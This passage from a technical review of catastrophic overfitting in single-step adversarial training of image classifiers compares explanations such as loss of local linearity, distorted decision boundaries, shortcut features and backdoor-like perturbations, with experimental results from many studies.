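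Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting can each occur without the other. PGD-10 training at 8/255 shows robust overfitting on long schedules but does not collapse. One-step training can do the same if the collapse is prevented. When de Jorge and colleagues trained networks on a long schedule with N-FGSM, their variant of FGSM with stronger noise, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 48.5% and ended at 36.6%, without a sudden drop at any point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise saw a slight decline but no collapse when they trained for up to 200 epochs with GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradient consistent around each image. Conversely, the ImageNet collapse after three epochs came far too early for a slow decline to explain it.

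Preventing collapse therefore does not remove the need to choose a good stopping point. Reporting only the best checkpoint of a long run may hide either problem.

### Early stopping

The simplest response to a collapse is to keep the network from just before it. Wong and colleagues did this by running PGD-5 on a single minibatch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopping when robust accuracy suddenly dropped. The check takes very little compute, and it yielded partly robust networks from runs that would have ended at 0.00% robust accuracy.

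| Training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from Wong and colleagues | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, full run | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Plain FGSM, early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM-RS, step 16/255, full run | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS, step 16/255, early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| PGD-7, full run | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The plain FGSM network that stopped early was about 11 points less accurate than the PGD-7 network on clean images and about 12 points less accurate under attack. This is probably because the collapse ended training while the learning rate was still high, and networks usually gain much of their accuracy as it falls. The stopped run took 7.9 minutes and the full one took 12.4, which puts the stop near epoch 19 of 30, when the learning rate was still about three quarters of its maximum. Li and colleagues' 25 runs fit this explanation. Those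 that collapsed before the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 50, had poor accuracy, while those that lasted longer beat the usual 30-epoch FGSM-RS run.

Early stopping also makes the result depend on when the collapse occurs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's early-stopped FGSM networks averaged 36.4% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.7 points over five seeds, compared with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for FGSM-RS.

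The check has to use a strong enough attack. Pan measured rising robustness in collapsed networks using a PGD-3 attack, but its three steps of 2/255 could move an input at most 6/255 within an 8/255 radius. Five steps were enough in Wong and colleagues' experiments, but ten are a safer choice.

### Recovery by a short switch to PGD

Training may not have to stop when robustness collapses, because the network can sometimes recover. Li and colleagues tested two 30-epoch FGSM-RS runs every ten batches during the last five epochs. One run collapsed and did not recover. The other had seemed robust when measured once per epoch, but it also lost robustness suddenly and regained it within a few batches. They concluded that a random start works mainly by helping training recover from collapses.

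One experiment tested this by removing the random start and using PGD training for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time. FGSM-RS without the PGD batches collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches, or roughly 38 epochs. Combining the random start with the PGD batches led to far fewer collapses than using PGD batches alone, so the random start must also help prevent collapse.

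Their final method works as follows:

1. Train with FGSM-RS, and every 20 batches measure PGD accuracy on a random batch of validation images.
2. If accuracy is more than 10 points lower than at the previous check, use PGD-10 for the next 20 batches.
3. Otherwise, continue with FGSM-RS.

The rule compares each check only with the one before, so 20 batches of PGD have to be enough to restore robustness. It will also raise false alarms, because with 128 images per check and a true accuracy of about 45%, chance alone would produce a 10-point drop roughly one time in twenty. A false alarm only slows the next 20 batches.

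Recovery allowed Li and colleagues to use the longer step-wise schedule. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 to 48.4%, from 46.1% for 30-epoch FGSM-RS, and increased training time from 12 to 28 minutes. PGD training reached 51.7% in 166 minutes. The gain was larger for a wide residual network, from 46.4% to 51.0%, but only 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues also tested whether one network had merely learned to resist PGD-10 by attacking it immediately after a recovery. It kept 39.4% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and 38.7% under FAB, so its robustness was not limited to PGD-10.

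Wang and colleagues switch between types of training on a fixed schedule, so they don't need to detect catastrophic overfitting. Their method trains for one epoch on blended clean images, one on single-step adversarial images and one on PGD-2 images, then repeats the cycle. These epochs use one, two and three passes per update respectively, for an average of two, the same as FGSM. On the 60-epoch schedule that made FGSM-RS collapse, the method reached 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10. PGD-7 training reached 49.0% but took nearly four times as long.

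## Loss of local linearity

FGSM works only if the gradient at the original image stays roughly the same over the full step. After catastrophic overfitting, the gradient changes almost completely over that step, so the training attack becomes harmless. Researchers broadly agree on this, but not on why training produces such a network.

### When one step is enough

If the gradient is constant, the linear approximation behind FGSM is exact, so more steps cannot improve on its perturbation. The same is true under a weaker condition, that no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the region, because FGSM uses only the signs. Moving an input value in the direction of its gradient entry's sign then always raises the loss, whatever the other values are, so the worst perturbation is the corner that FGSM picks.

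Curvature can break both conditions. For a smooth loss, the second-order expansion is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g·δ is the linear term, g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, and H is the Hessian, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which gᵢ changes as the j-th value of the image increases. FGSM ignores the last term, which measures curvature. Doubling the radius doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term, which is consistent with the greater risk of collapse at large radii. The squared length of an FGSM perturbation also grows with the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 it is about 3.0, so the curvature term can raise the loss by as much as 1.5λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H.

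The expansion is only a guide for real networks. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. This makes the network's output piecewise linear, with much of the curvature concentrated where units switch on or off. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the error of the linear approximation on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They took perturbations with every entry at ±8/255 and set varying shares of the entries to zero. The error depended strongly on the perturbation's total length, even though the largest entry stayed the same. It was also larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones. This supports their view that a random start helps by making perturbations shorter on average.

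### A two-pixel example

Consider an image with two values, where an attacker can change the first by a and the second by b, each between −1 and 1. Let the change in the loss be

0.2a + 0.1b − h·ab

The number h sets the curvature. The gradient is (0.2 − hb, 0.1 − ha). At the unaltered image this equals (0.2, 0.1), so FGSM gives (1, 1) for every h. The loss is linear in a when b is fixed and linear in b when a is fixed, so the worst perturbation is always one of the four corners.

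| Corner (a, b) | Change in loss | h = 0.05 | h = 0.2 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), chosen by FGSM | 0.3 − h | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 + h | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.1 + h | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.3 − h | −0.35 | −0.50 | −1.30 |

For h below 0.1, neither entry of the gradient changes sign in the region, and FGSM finds the worst corner. Between 0.1 and 0.3, FGSM still raises the loss but misses the worst corner. Above 0.3, it lowers the loss, which makes the image easier to classify. At h = 1, FGSM lowers the loss by 0.7, while the corner (1, −1) raises it by 1.1.

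A multi-step attack can find that corner. At (0.3, −0.1) with h = 1, the gradient is (0.3, −0.2), so the attack increases a and decreases b. Both signs stay the same after that, so the attack reaches (1, −1) in four steps of 0.25.

The attack's result also depends on its starting point and step size. From (0, 0), a step of 0.25 leads to (0.25, 0.25), where both entries of the gradient are negative, so the next step returns to (0, 0) and the attack alternates between these two points forever. With steps of 0.04, it follows the FGSM direction as far as (0.12, 0.12), where the second entry of the gradient has turned negative, and then moves toward (1, −1). Strong curvature can therefore make a badly tuned multi-step attack fail as well, which is one reason to test with random restarts.

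FGSM fails here because it chooses the wrong corner of the perturbation region; training on corners is not harmful in itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed this for real networks by moving every PGD-10 perturbation to a corner before training on it. The resulting models averaged 50.6% robust accuracy against PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training.

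### Gradient alignment

To follow local linearity during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment:

alignment = E [ cos( g(x), g(x + η) ) ]

Here g(x) is the input gradient at the image x, and η is random noise with each entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. E averages over images and noise. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. In the two-pixel example, the cosine between the gradients at (0, 0) and (0.3, −0.1) is above 0.99 for h = 0.05 but 0.50 for h = 1. Computing the measure takes only one extra gradient per image.

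In their FGSM-trained ResNet-18, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch in which robustness collapsed. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so by then the gradient at an image was almost unrelated to the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which describes how the attack behaves on the loss surface rather than the surface itself, dropped in the same way and closely tracked gradient alignment throughout their experiments.

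Other groups found the same break with different measures. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that local linearity changed drastically at the collapse, while TRADES, a multi-step method, kept the linearity error negligible throughout training. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's output scores on FGSM images with its scores on PGD-7 images. The distance between the two sets of scores jumped when robustness collapsed, at around epoch 30 for plain FGSM and epoch 180 for FGSM-RS, but stayed stable in PGD-7 training.

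A slow decline in gradient alignment seems harmless, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a loss of robustness only alongside a sharp drop. Alignment fell gradually during PGD training on CIFAR-10 and during FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, where FGSM training did not collapse.

Pan found a short warning period before a collapse, in which the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. PGD-10 accuracy fell only afterwards, as one would expect if the failing attack causes the loss of robustness.

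Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, followed a collapse batch by batch using DeepFool. This attack repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it needs more rounds when the network is less linear. They restarted a ResNet-18 from just before its collapse, with 196 batches per epoch:

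- Up to batch 140, the network was robust, and longer FGSM steps did more damage than shorter ones.
- From batch 140 to 392, DeepFool needed rapidly more rounds, PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero, and FGSM steps of every length lost their effect.
- After batch 392, the input gradients grew quickly, and a fifth of an FGSM step did more damage than a whole one.

The two-pixel example behaves like the last stage. At h = 1, the loss along the FGSM direction peaks at 15% of the full step and then falls below its starting value.

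### A network with four filters

The source of the non-linearity is hard to find in a ResNet-18, which has millions of weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained a network with a single convolutional layer on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at ε = 10/255. Each of the layer's four filters slid a 3 × 3 grid of weights per colour channel across the image. The filter outputs went through ReLU units and then directly to the output layer.

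This tiny network also overfit catastrophically, around epoch 6. Its loss under PGD grew roughly tenfold while its loss under FGSM fell, and gradient alignment dropped at the same time. Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not require a deep or overparameterized network.

One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector, in the red and green channels. A textbook Laplace filter multiplies the central pixel by 4 and subtracts the four pixels next to it, so its output is zero on an evenly coloured patch. Independent noise of up to ε per pixel does not cancel, and typically changes the output by about 2.6ε. After the collapse, this filter and the weights that carry its output grew much larger, so the filter dominated the network's predictions and gradients.

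When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because they changed one component and local linearity largely returned.

The arithmetic is simple for a network with one filter and non-overlapping patches. A patch contributes to the input gradient only if its ReLU unit is on. If all patches have equal weight in the output, the cosine between the gradients at the clean and noisy images is

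(patches on in both) / √(patches on in the clean image × patches on in the noisy image)

With the Laplace filter, most units were off for the clean image, and noise switched nearly half of them on. Suppose the filter has 100 units, one per patch. If one is on without noise and noise switches on 48 more, the cosine is 1/√(1 × 49), or 0.14, even though the filter has not changed. An ordinary filter responds much less to noise, so most of its units stay as they were.

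### Why FGSM works at first

If a single filter can ruin local linearity, one might expect FGSM training to fail from the first update. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved a lemma that explains why it does not. It covers a one-layer network with Gaussian random weights and zero biases, and image patches with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As the numbers of filters and patches grow without limit,

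alignment ≥ max( 1 − √2 · √E[exp(−s²/ε²)], 0.5 )

where s is the response of a random filter, scaled to length 1, to a random patch.

Noise changes the gradient only by switching units on or off, and it rarely does this when a filter's response to the patch is much larger than ε. For 3 × 3 colour patches, s is typically about 0.6, while a radius of 10/255 is about 0.04. The exponential is then close to zero for most filters, and the bound is about 0.7. The floor of 0.5 holds for any radius because the noise is symmetric, so it is at least as likely to leave an active unit on as to switch it off.

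The lemma does not cover deep networks, but the ResNet-18 also started with a high alignment, 0.85. With standard random weights, FGSM therefore starts with a nearly linear loss, and early training produces real robustness. Alignment was even higher just before the collapse than at the start. The lemma does not explain the collapse, because it assumes independent random weights and training soon makes them dependent.

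### Why training moves there

FGSM stops working because the network becomes non-linear. Whether non-linearity also explains the collapse depends on what makes the network non-linear. The two-pixel example helps separate these two questions.

Suppose training can adjust h. A weight update holds the perturbation fixed, so FGSM training lowers the loss at (1, 1), which is 0.3 − h, and raising h is one way to do so. While h is below 0.1, PGD training can lower its loss the same way, because (1, 1) is also the worst corner. Once h exceeds 0.1, a successful PGD attack finds (1, −1) instead, where the loss is 0.1 + h, and the next update pushes h back down. FGSM stays at (1, 1), so its updates keep pushing h up, and as the attack weakens, training does less to limit the curvature.

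However, training could also lower the loss at (1, 1) by shrinking the slopes 0.2 and 0.1, which would make the network more robust. For many epochs, FGSM training does improve robustness. The linearity argument does not explain why training would later lower the loss by increasing curvature instead.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, measured a similar sequence in real networks. They measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. On a version of CIFAR-10 with an artificial pattern added for each class, curvature rose steeply in both FGSM and PGD training. Around epoch 8, it levelled off under PGD but shot up under FGSM, ending 100 times higher. On the original CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two curves also rose at similar rates before separating.

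The initial rise in curvature therefore does not depend on a one-step attack. Unlike FGSM training, PGD training limits the curvature, but this difference does not explain why it rises at all. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that earlier work had not identified the cause, and propose that networks become more non-linear when they combine easy features of the data with harder, more robust ones.

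Some loss of local linearity seems to be necessary for catastrophic overfitting, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalty keeps gradient alignment high and prevents the overfitting. But Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that this loss may not be sufficient. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255, and its accuracy under PGD-10 kept rising after alignment had fallen considerably. Accuracy later dropped, then recovered while alignment was close to zero.

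This counterexample deserves attention, but the evidence for it is weak. The network was small and much less accurate than a ResNet-18, and the adversarial test set had only 1,000 images. PGD-10 may also overestimate robustness when the gradient changes so much from point to point. Even if the result is right, it is consistent with the mathematics, because FGSM needs the right signs, not a constant gradient. The result does show that low alignment does not prove a network has collapsed.

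Whether aligning gradients prevents collapse also depends on which points are compared. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) aligned the gradient at each image with the gradient at its FGSM point instead of a random point, and the network still collapsed. They think a network can learn to recognize FGSM perturbations, so aligning the gradient at that one point leaves the rest of the region around the image unprotected.

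Several researchers have concluded that local linearity is only part of the explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli wrote that their geometric analysis shows why the attack loses its effect, but that the cause of the collapse needed more study. Pan likewise objects to explanations that focus on the attack, and looks for the cause in how the weights drift. *ZeroGrad* (2021) traces the collapse to huge weight updates that can occur near a minimum of the loss. In 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the field still lacked a systematic explanation.

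### Looking for the filter in deep networks

The four-filter experiment raised the possibility that a few filters might also be responsible in deep networks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify any. He et al. later came closer with a ResNet-18 that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255. They ranked the 64 channels of its first layer by how much their outputs varied across the training images. Removing the top channel cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a healthy network from the same run, removing the top channel changed FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points.

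The channels with the most variable outputs also had the most variable weights, which suggests that they respond to fine detail, like the Laplace filter. A single channel can thus account for most of a collapsed network's apparent resistance to FGSM.

But removing it did not make the network robust. Accuracy under PGD stayed below 3%, and robustness returned only after some further epochs of training. In a wide residual network, whose first layer has only 16 channels, removing one lowered FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points and also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points.

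The damage seems to be concentrated in the early layers but not confined to one filter. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM-RS at 16/255 and tested how much small random changes to each layer's weights affected the loss. As the network collapsed, the early layers became sensitive first and ended up the most distorted. Removing the largest 10% of weights in layers 1 to 5 reduced FGSM accuracy by 22 points but raised PGD accuracy to only 2.65%. Removing the same share in layers 14 to 17 had less effect.

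## Shortcut features and distorted decision boundaries

After catastrophic overfitting, a network may withstand a full FGSM step yet fail against a shorter step in the same direction. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, called this decision boundary distortion and attributed it to the fixed length of the training perturbations. Researchers have since studied what the overfitted network has learned and whether something in the training images led it to learn this.

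### Weak points between the image and the full step

Kim and colleagues tracked an FGSM-RS run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. About 240 batches into the 71st of 200 epochs, accuracy under PGD-7 began to fall while accuracy under FGSM rose. The PGD-7 perturbations also became smaller on average, which suggests that the model was misclassifying points well inside the allowed region.

To measure this, they took the images that a network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and tested 100 step lengths per image. Distortion is the share of these images for which some shorter step in the same direction causes an error. Networks trained with PGD-2 or TRADES had zero distortion throughout. In the FGSM-RS run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD-7 accuracy dropped. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, when the network recovered, and then returned permanently. Distortion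 and the loss of PGD-7 accuracy are therefore probably connected, but the timing does not show which causes the other.

Training only on perturbations of one length allows the decision boundary to become distorted. While the loss is nearly linear, the end of the step has the highest loss along the FGSM direction. Once the loss surface bends, a weight update can lower the loss at the end of the step and raise it halfway along, and training includes no examples at the halfway point to correct this. A random start does not add examples there, because nearly every image still gets a perturbation of the same overall size. With a step of 10/255, about 62% of the entries in an FGSM-RS perturbation end at the edge of the allowed region, and the variation among entries averages out over all 3,072.

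Kim and colleagues therefore choose a length for each image:

1. Add random noise to the image, classify the result, and compute the one-step perturbation δ.
2. Classify the image at c equally spaced points along δ, the last of which is the full step.
3. Train on the first of these points that the network gets wrong. If it gets all of them right, use the full step. If it already misclassified the noisy image in step 1, use the clean image.

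The extra checks need only forward passes, so they are fairly cheap.

| Training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 200 epochs | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Length chosen per image, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

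The method prevented collapse, but the network's accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 6.6 points lower than with PGD-7 training. Its accuracy on the training images under a PGD-7 attack was close to 100%, so much of the remaining problem was robust overfitting. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* also reports lower robustness for this method than for its own. The method is not fully reliable, since it collapsed on CIFAR-100 in one of Wang and colleagues' runs.

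Early in training the network misclassifies most images, so the method starts with very small perturbations and enlarges them as the network improves. Kim and colleagues tested whether this growth alone explains the benefit by running FGSM-RS with a radius that matched their method's average perturbation size at each epoch. FGSM-RS still collapsed, so fitting the perturbation size to each image must matter. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives a reason why images might need different perturbation sizes. When FGSM-RS was trained on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 with increasing step sizes, it collapsed first on the subsets with large input gradients.

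*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) finds a similar sign of collapse with a different attack, whose perturbations stay short when the gradient keeps changing from step to step. In an FGSM training run at 8/255, these perturbations shrank as robustness collapsed around epoch 23. Even a two-step version of the attack showed the change, though it fooled the network only 16% of the time.

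However, a network can lose its robustness without distortion along the FGSM direction. In the run that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed batch by batch, PGD-10 accuracy reached zero when FGSM steps of every length had lost their effect. They also saw collapse in training with a one-step version of DeepFool, where no new decision boundary appeared. Many collapsed networks do show distortion, but this does not explain why training bends the loss surface.

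### Inducing a collapse by changing the data

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argued that watching networks collapse could not identify the cause, so they tried to produce collapses where none would otherwise occur. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, chosen by the image's class:

x̃ = x + βv(y)

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y. Its entries are all +1 or −1, so the pattern changes each value in the image by ±β, and β can be compared directly with the radius ε. The patterns were smooth and overlapped with the broad shapes in natural photographs. They are very easy to learn, but whether they survive an attack depends on β.

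A simplified case with two classes shows why. Suppose the pattern is +βu for one class and −βu for the other, where u is a direction of length 1, and a linear classifier looks only at the sign of u·x̃. The original image also contributes to this number, by some amount u·x between −γ and γ. For an image of the positive class,

u·x̃ = u·x + β ≥ β − γ

The classifier is therefore correct on every clean image if β is larger than γ, and no attack shorter than β − γ can change its prediction. For example, if β = 8 and γ = 3, it is robust to any attack shorter than 5. The pattern alone may not be enough against an attack of length 6, so a robust classifier has to use the original image as well.

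Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with FGSM on many combinations of β and ε. The important cases are ε = 4/255 and 6/255, where FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10 did not collapse.

| Pattern strength | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| β well below ε | About the same as on CIFAR-10 | About the same as on CIFAR-10 |
| β close to ε | Rises to 100% as β passes ε | Zero, because training collapses |
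| β well above ε | 100% | High |

Training collapsed when the pattern was of intermediate strength, strong enough to identify the class on clean images but too weak to withstand the attack alone. A weaker pattern did not help against the attack, while a stronger one was sufficient by itself. No such intermediate range appeared at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, training collapsed for most values of β, as it often does without any pattern.

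The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It occurred with a larger network and under a limit on the perturbation's total length as well. On the ImageNet subset, even PGD with 50 steps found almost no adversarial examples after the collapse. Only AutoAttack exposed the failure, so a PGD check during training would have missed it.

### From features to curvature

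To find out which features the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained them on injected images with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, then tested them on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test set: the original, one with the same patterns as the training data, and a shuffled version in which each image carried the pattern of a different class. A network that relied on the patterns would misclassify the shuffled images.

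| Training on injected images | Original images | Injected images | Shuffled patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About chance | Nearly perfect | Near zero |
| PGD | Above chance | Higher than on the original | Lower than on the original, but above chance |
| FGSM, before collapse | Similar to PGD | Similar to PGD | Similar to PGD |
| FGSM, after collapse | Drops sharply | High on clean images, zero under attack | Drops sharply |

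With ordinary training, the network used only the patterns. With PGD training, it combined them with the content of the photographs, because robustness at this radius required both. With FGSM training, it also combined them for about eight epochs, but then training collapsed and the network's predictions depended almost entirely on the patterns, as in ordinary training.

The collapse coincided with the explosion in curvature under FGSM training. To test whether the earlier rise, which PGD training shares, comes from combining two kinds of features, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed from each photograph whatever component it shared with the patterns, and only then added the pattern:

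x̃ = P(x) + βv(y)

where P(x) is the photograph without that component. None of the combinations of β and ε they had used before now led to collapse, and curvature stayed low under both training methods. The networks relied on the photographs when β was below ε and on the patterns when it was above.

They also measured how much the networks had learned about the photographs by training linear classifiers on the output of the last hidden layer. In PGD training, the classifiers' accuracy on original CIFAR-10 images rose along with curvature. In FGSM training, it rose at a similar rate until the collapse and then declined. Accuracy stayed low when the patterns and photographs did not overlap.

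Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a learning shortcut. To be robust, the network must combine easy features with harder ones, which raises the curvature. High curvature makes the FGSM attack ineffective, so training no longer requires the harder features. The network then loses them, because the easy features are enough for high accuracy. Unlike the local-linearity account, this explanation offers a cause for the rise in curvature.

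They also prove that some classification tasks have this structure. In their construction, one number separates the classes by a thin margin, so a linear rule is accurate on clean data. A robust rule must also use the parity of several binary inputs (whether an odd or even number of them equal 1), which no linear rule can compute. This proves that robustness can require extra non-linear features, but not that CIFAR-10 is such a task.

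### How far the injection result reaches

The injection experiments are better causal evidence than observations of ordinary runs, because the researchers changed the data and collapse followed. They show that a feature can cause collapse, but not that every collapse has this cause. Nobody has identified the features that would play the role of v(y) in unmodified photographs.

The best evidence about natural images comes from an experiment in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 with a low-pass filter and trained on the filtered images.

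| Training method and radius | PGD-50-10, original images | PGD-50-10, filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD-10, 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-10, 16/255 | 29.2% | 28.4% |

At 8/255, removing a few high-frequency components prevented collapse and barely hurt PGD training. At 16/255, no amount of filtering helped. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspect that other features stop being robust at the larger radius and take over the role of the removed components. This explanation is possible but hard to refute, because one can always attribute a filter's failure to some remaining feature. Alternatively, a large enough step may break the linear approximation whatever the data contain.

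Random patterns also induced collapse at 6/255, although they overlap much less with photographs than smooth patterns do. Either a small overlap is enough, or overlap matters less than the experiment with separated features suggests. In that experiment, the patterns that did not overlap with the photographs were also robust by themselves up to a radius set by β, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of overlap.

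### Label information in the perturbation

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe FGSM perturbations after a collapse as meaningless. The perturbations were visibly aligned with the injected patterns before the collapse, but afterwards the alignment fell to the level expected of two random vectors. The perturbations also shifted from broad shapes to fine detail.

He and colleagues disagree. They argue that a collapsed network can identify its own perturbations and infer from them which label the attack used. They call this self-fitting, and it is related to the earlier idea of label leaking. To test it, they gave each image a random label, took an FGSM step computed with that label, and counted how often the network then predicted the random label. An effective FGSM step makes the label it uses less likely, so a network that has not collapsed should predict the random label less than 10% of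 the time. After collapse, their ResNet-18 predicted it about 40% of the time at 8/255 and more than 90% at 16/255, where the perturbation determined the prediction almost regardless of the image.

They also object that if the perturbations were meaningless, a network would be about as accurate on FGSM images as on clean ones. Their collapsed network at 8/255 was only 75.9% accurate on clean images and far more accurate on FGSM images, so the perturbations must have been helping. Both findings can be true, because a perturbation that no longer resembles the injected pattern can still carry the label in fine detail. The first-layer channel that He and colleagues' network depended on seemed to respond to such detail.

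It is less clear that self-fitting causes the collapse. In He and colleagues' runs, random-label accuracy climbed gradually in the epochs after robustness vanished, as one would expect if the network learned to exploit the perturbations once they stopped being harmful. Collapsed networks also don't always benefit from the perturbations. Wang and colleagues' collapsed plain FGSM network was far less accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

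He and colleagues predicted that if the network can infer the label from the last step, starting that step from a better point should not prevent collapse. This prediction did hold up when they ran a seven-step PGD attack and then added the single step, at 16/255. Training was unstable and sometimes regained robustness, but eventually collapsed.

### Large weights in the early layers

Lin and colleagues trace the shortcut to large weights. They computed the singular values of each convolutional layer, which measure how strongly the layer can amplify different input patterns. Before collapse these values were fairly even. Afterwards the largest had grown in every layer and nearly tripled in the early layers. Unlike removing large weights from the early layers, removing small ones hardly affected accuracy under FGSM or PGD. Lin and colleagues call this dependence on large weights a pseudo-robust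 shortcut because it protects only against one-step attacks.

If collapse depends on such weights, perturbing them during training should prevent it. Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP) moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss, most strongly in the first layer and less in each later one. It reuses the backward pass that FGSM already needs, so training takes only 7% longer. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, LAP raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of FGSM-RS training from 0% to 15.7%, while PGD-10 training reached 22.0%.

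LAP's success only modestly supports the shortcut explanation. Random weight perturbations also prevented collapse, though they gave just 11.2%, so the benefit may come from keeping the network insensitive to weight changes in general. Perturbing only the first layer did not work, so the shortcut does not seem to be confined to one layer.

### Lost features and hidden triggers

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study which features a network loses. Some features are shared by several classes, as wheels are by cars and trucks. For each class, they measured how much every feature in the last hidden layer contributed to the score on adversarial images, then compared these contributions between classes. Their similarity measure is the sum of the positive cosines over all pairs of classes, so a high value means that classes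 share features.

In multi-step training at 8/255, the score fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end, after robust overfitting. In one-step training, it was 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features underlies both failures.

This is the weakest of the causal claims. The evidence on collapse is a correlation from one setting, and a network that has just lost its robust features would score low whatever caused the loss. The score also uses adversarial images, nearly all of which fool a collapsed network. Under the proposed mechanism, shared features raise the scores of wrong classes, so training drops these features to reduce the loss further. That would also happen under PGD, and it does not explain why the collapse is sudden and specific to weak attacks.

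Zhao and colleagues compare collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small trigger to some training images so that the network later assigns a chosen class to any image containing it. A closer parallel is "unlearnable" data, where every training image contains a pattern tied to its correct class. A network trained on such data learns the patterns and does badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues argue that the network's own perturbations act as these patterns in one-step training.

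The main test penalized perturbations that resemble the running average for their class. If collapse depends on a pattern shared across a class, discouraging such patterns should prevent it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the penalty raised the accuracy of models trained with FGSM-RS from 0.0% to 21.0% under PGD-50 and from 0.0% to 14.8% under AutoAttack. However, the published formula applies the penalty to gradient signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so as written it would not change the weights.

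They also tried standard methods for removing backdoors. After FGSM-RS collapsed, they trained on clean images for one epoch, and one-step training then continued without another collapse in all three runs. They warn, however, that collapse tends to recur. Updating only the first few layers during that epoch failed in all three runs. Resetting those layers to random values and training the rest succeeded, which fits Lin and colleagues' view that the early layers matter.

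Other measurements fit the trigger account less well. If each class had its own trigger, perturbations for different classes should differ. They did in the healthy network, but in the collapsed one their distributions overlapped completely. Perturbations within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. Zhao and colleagues respond that the trigger is a small part of each perturbation. If so, it would have to be too small to show up in these comparisons but strong enough to control the network's predictions.

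### Telling the accounts apart

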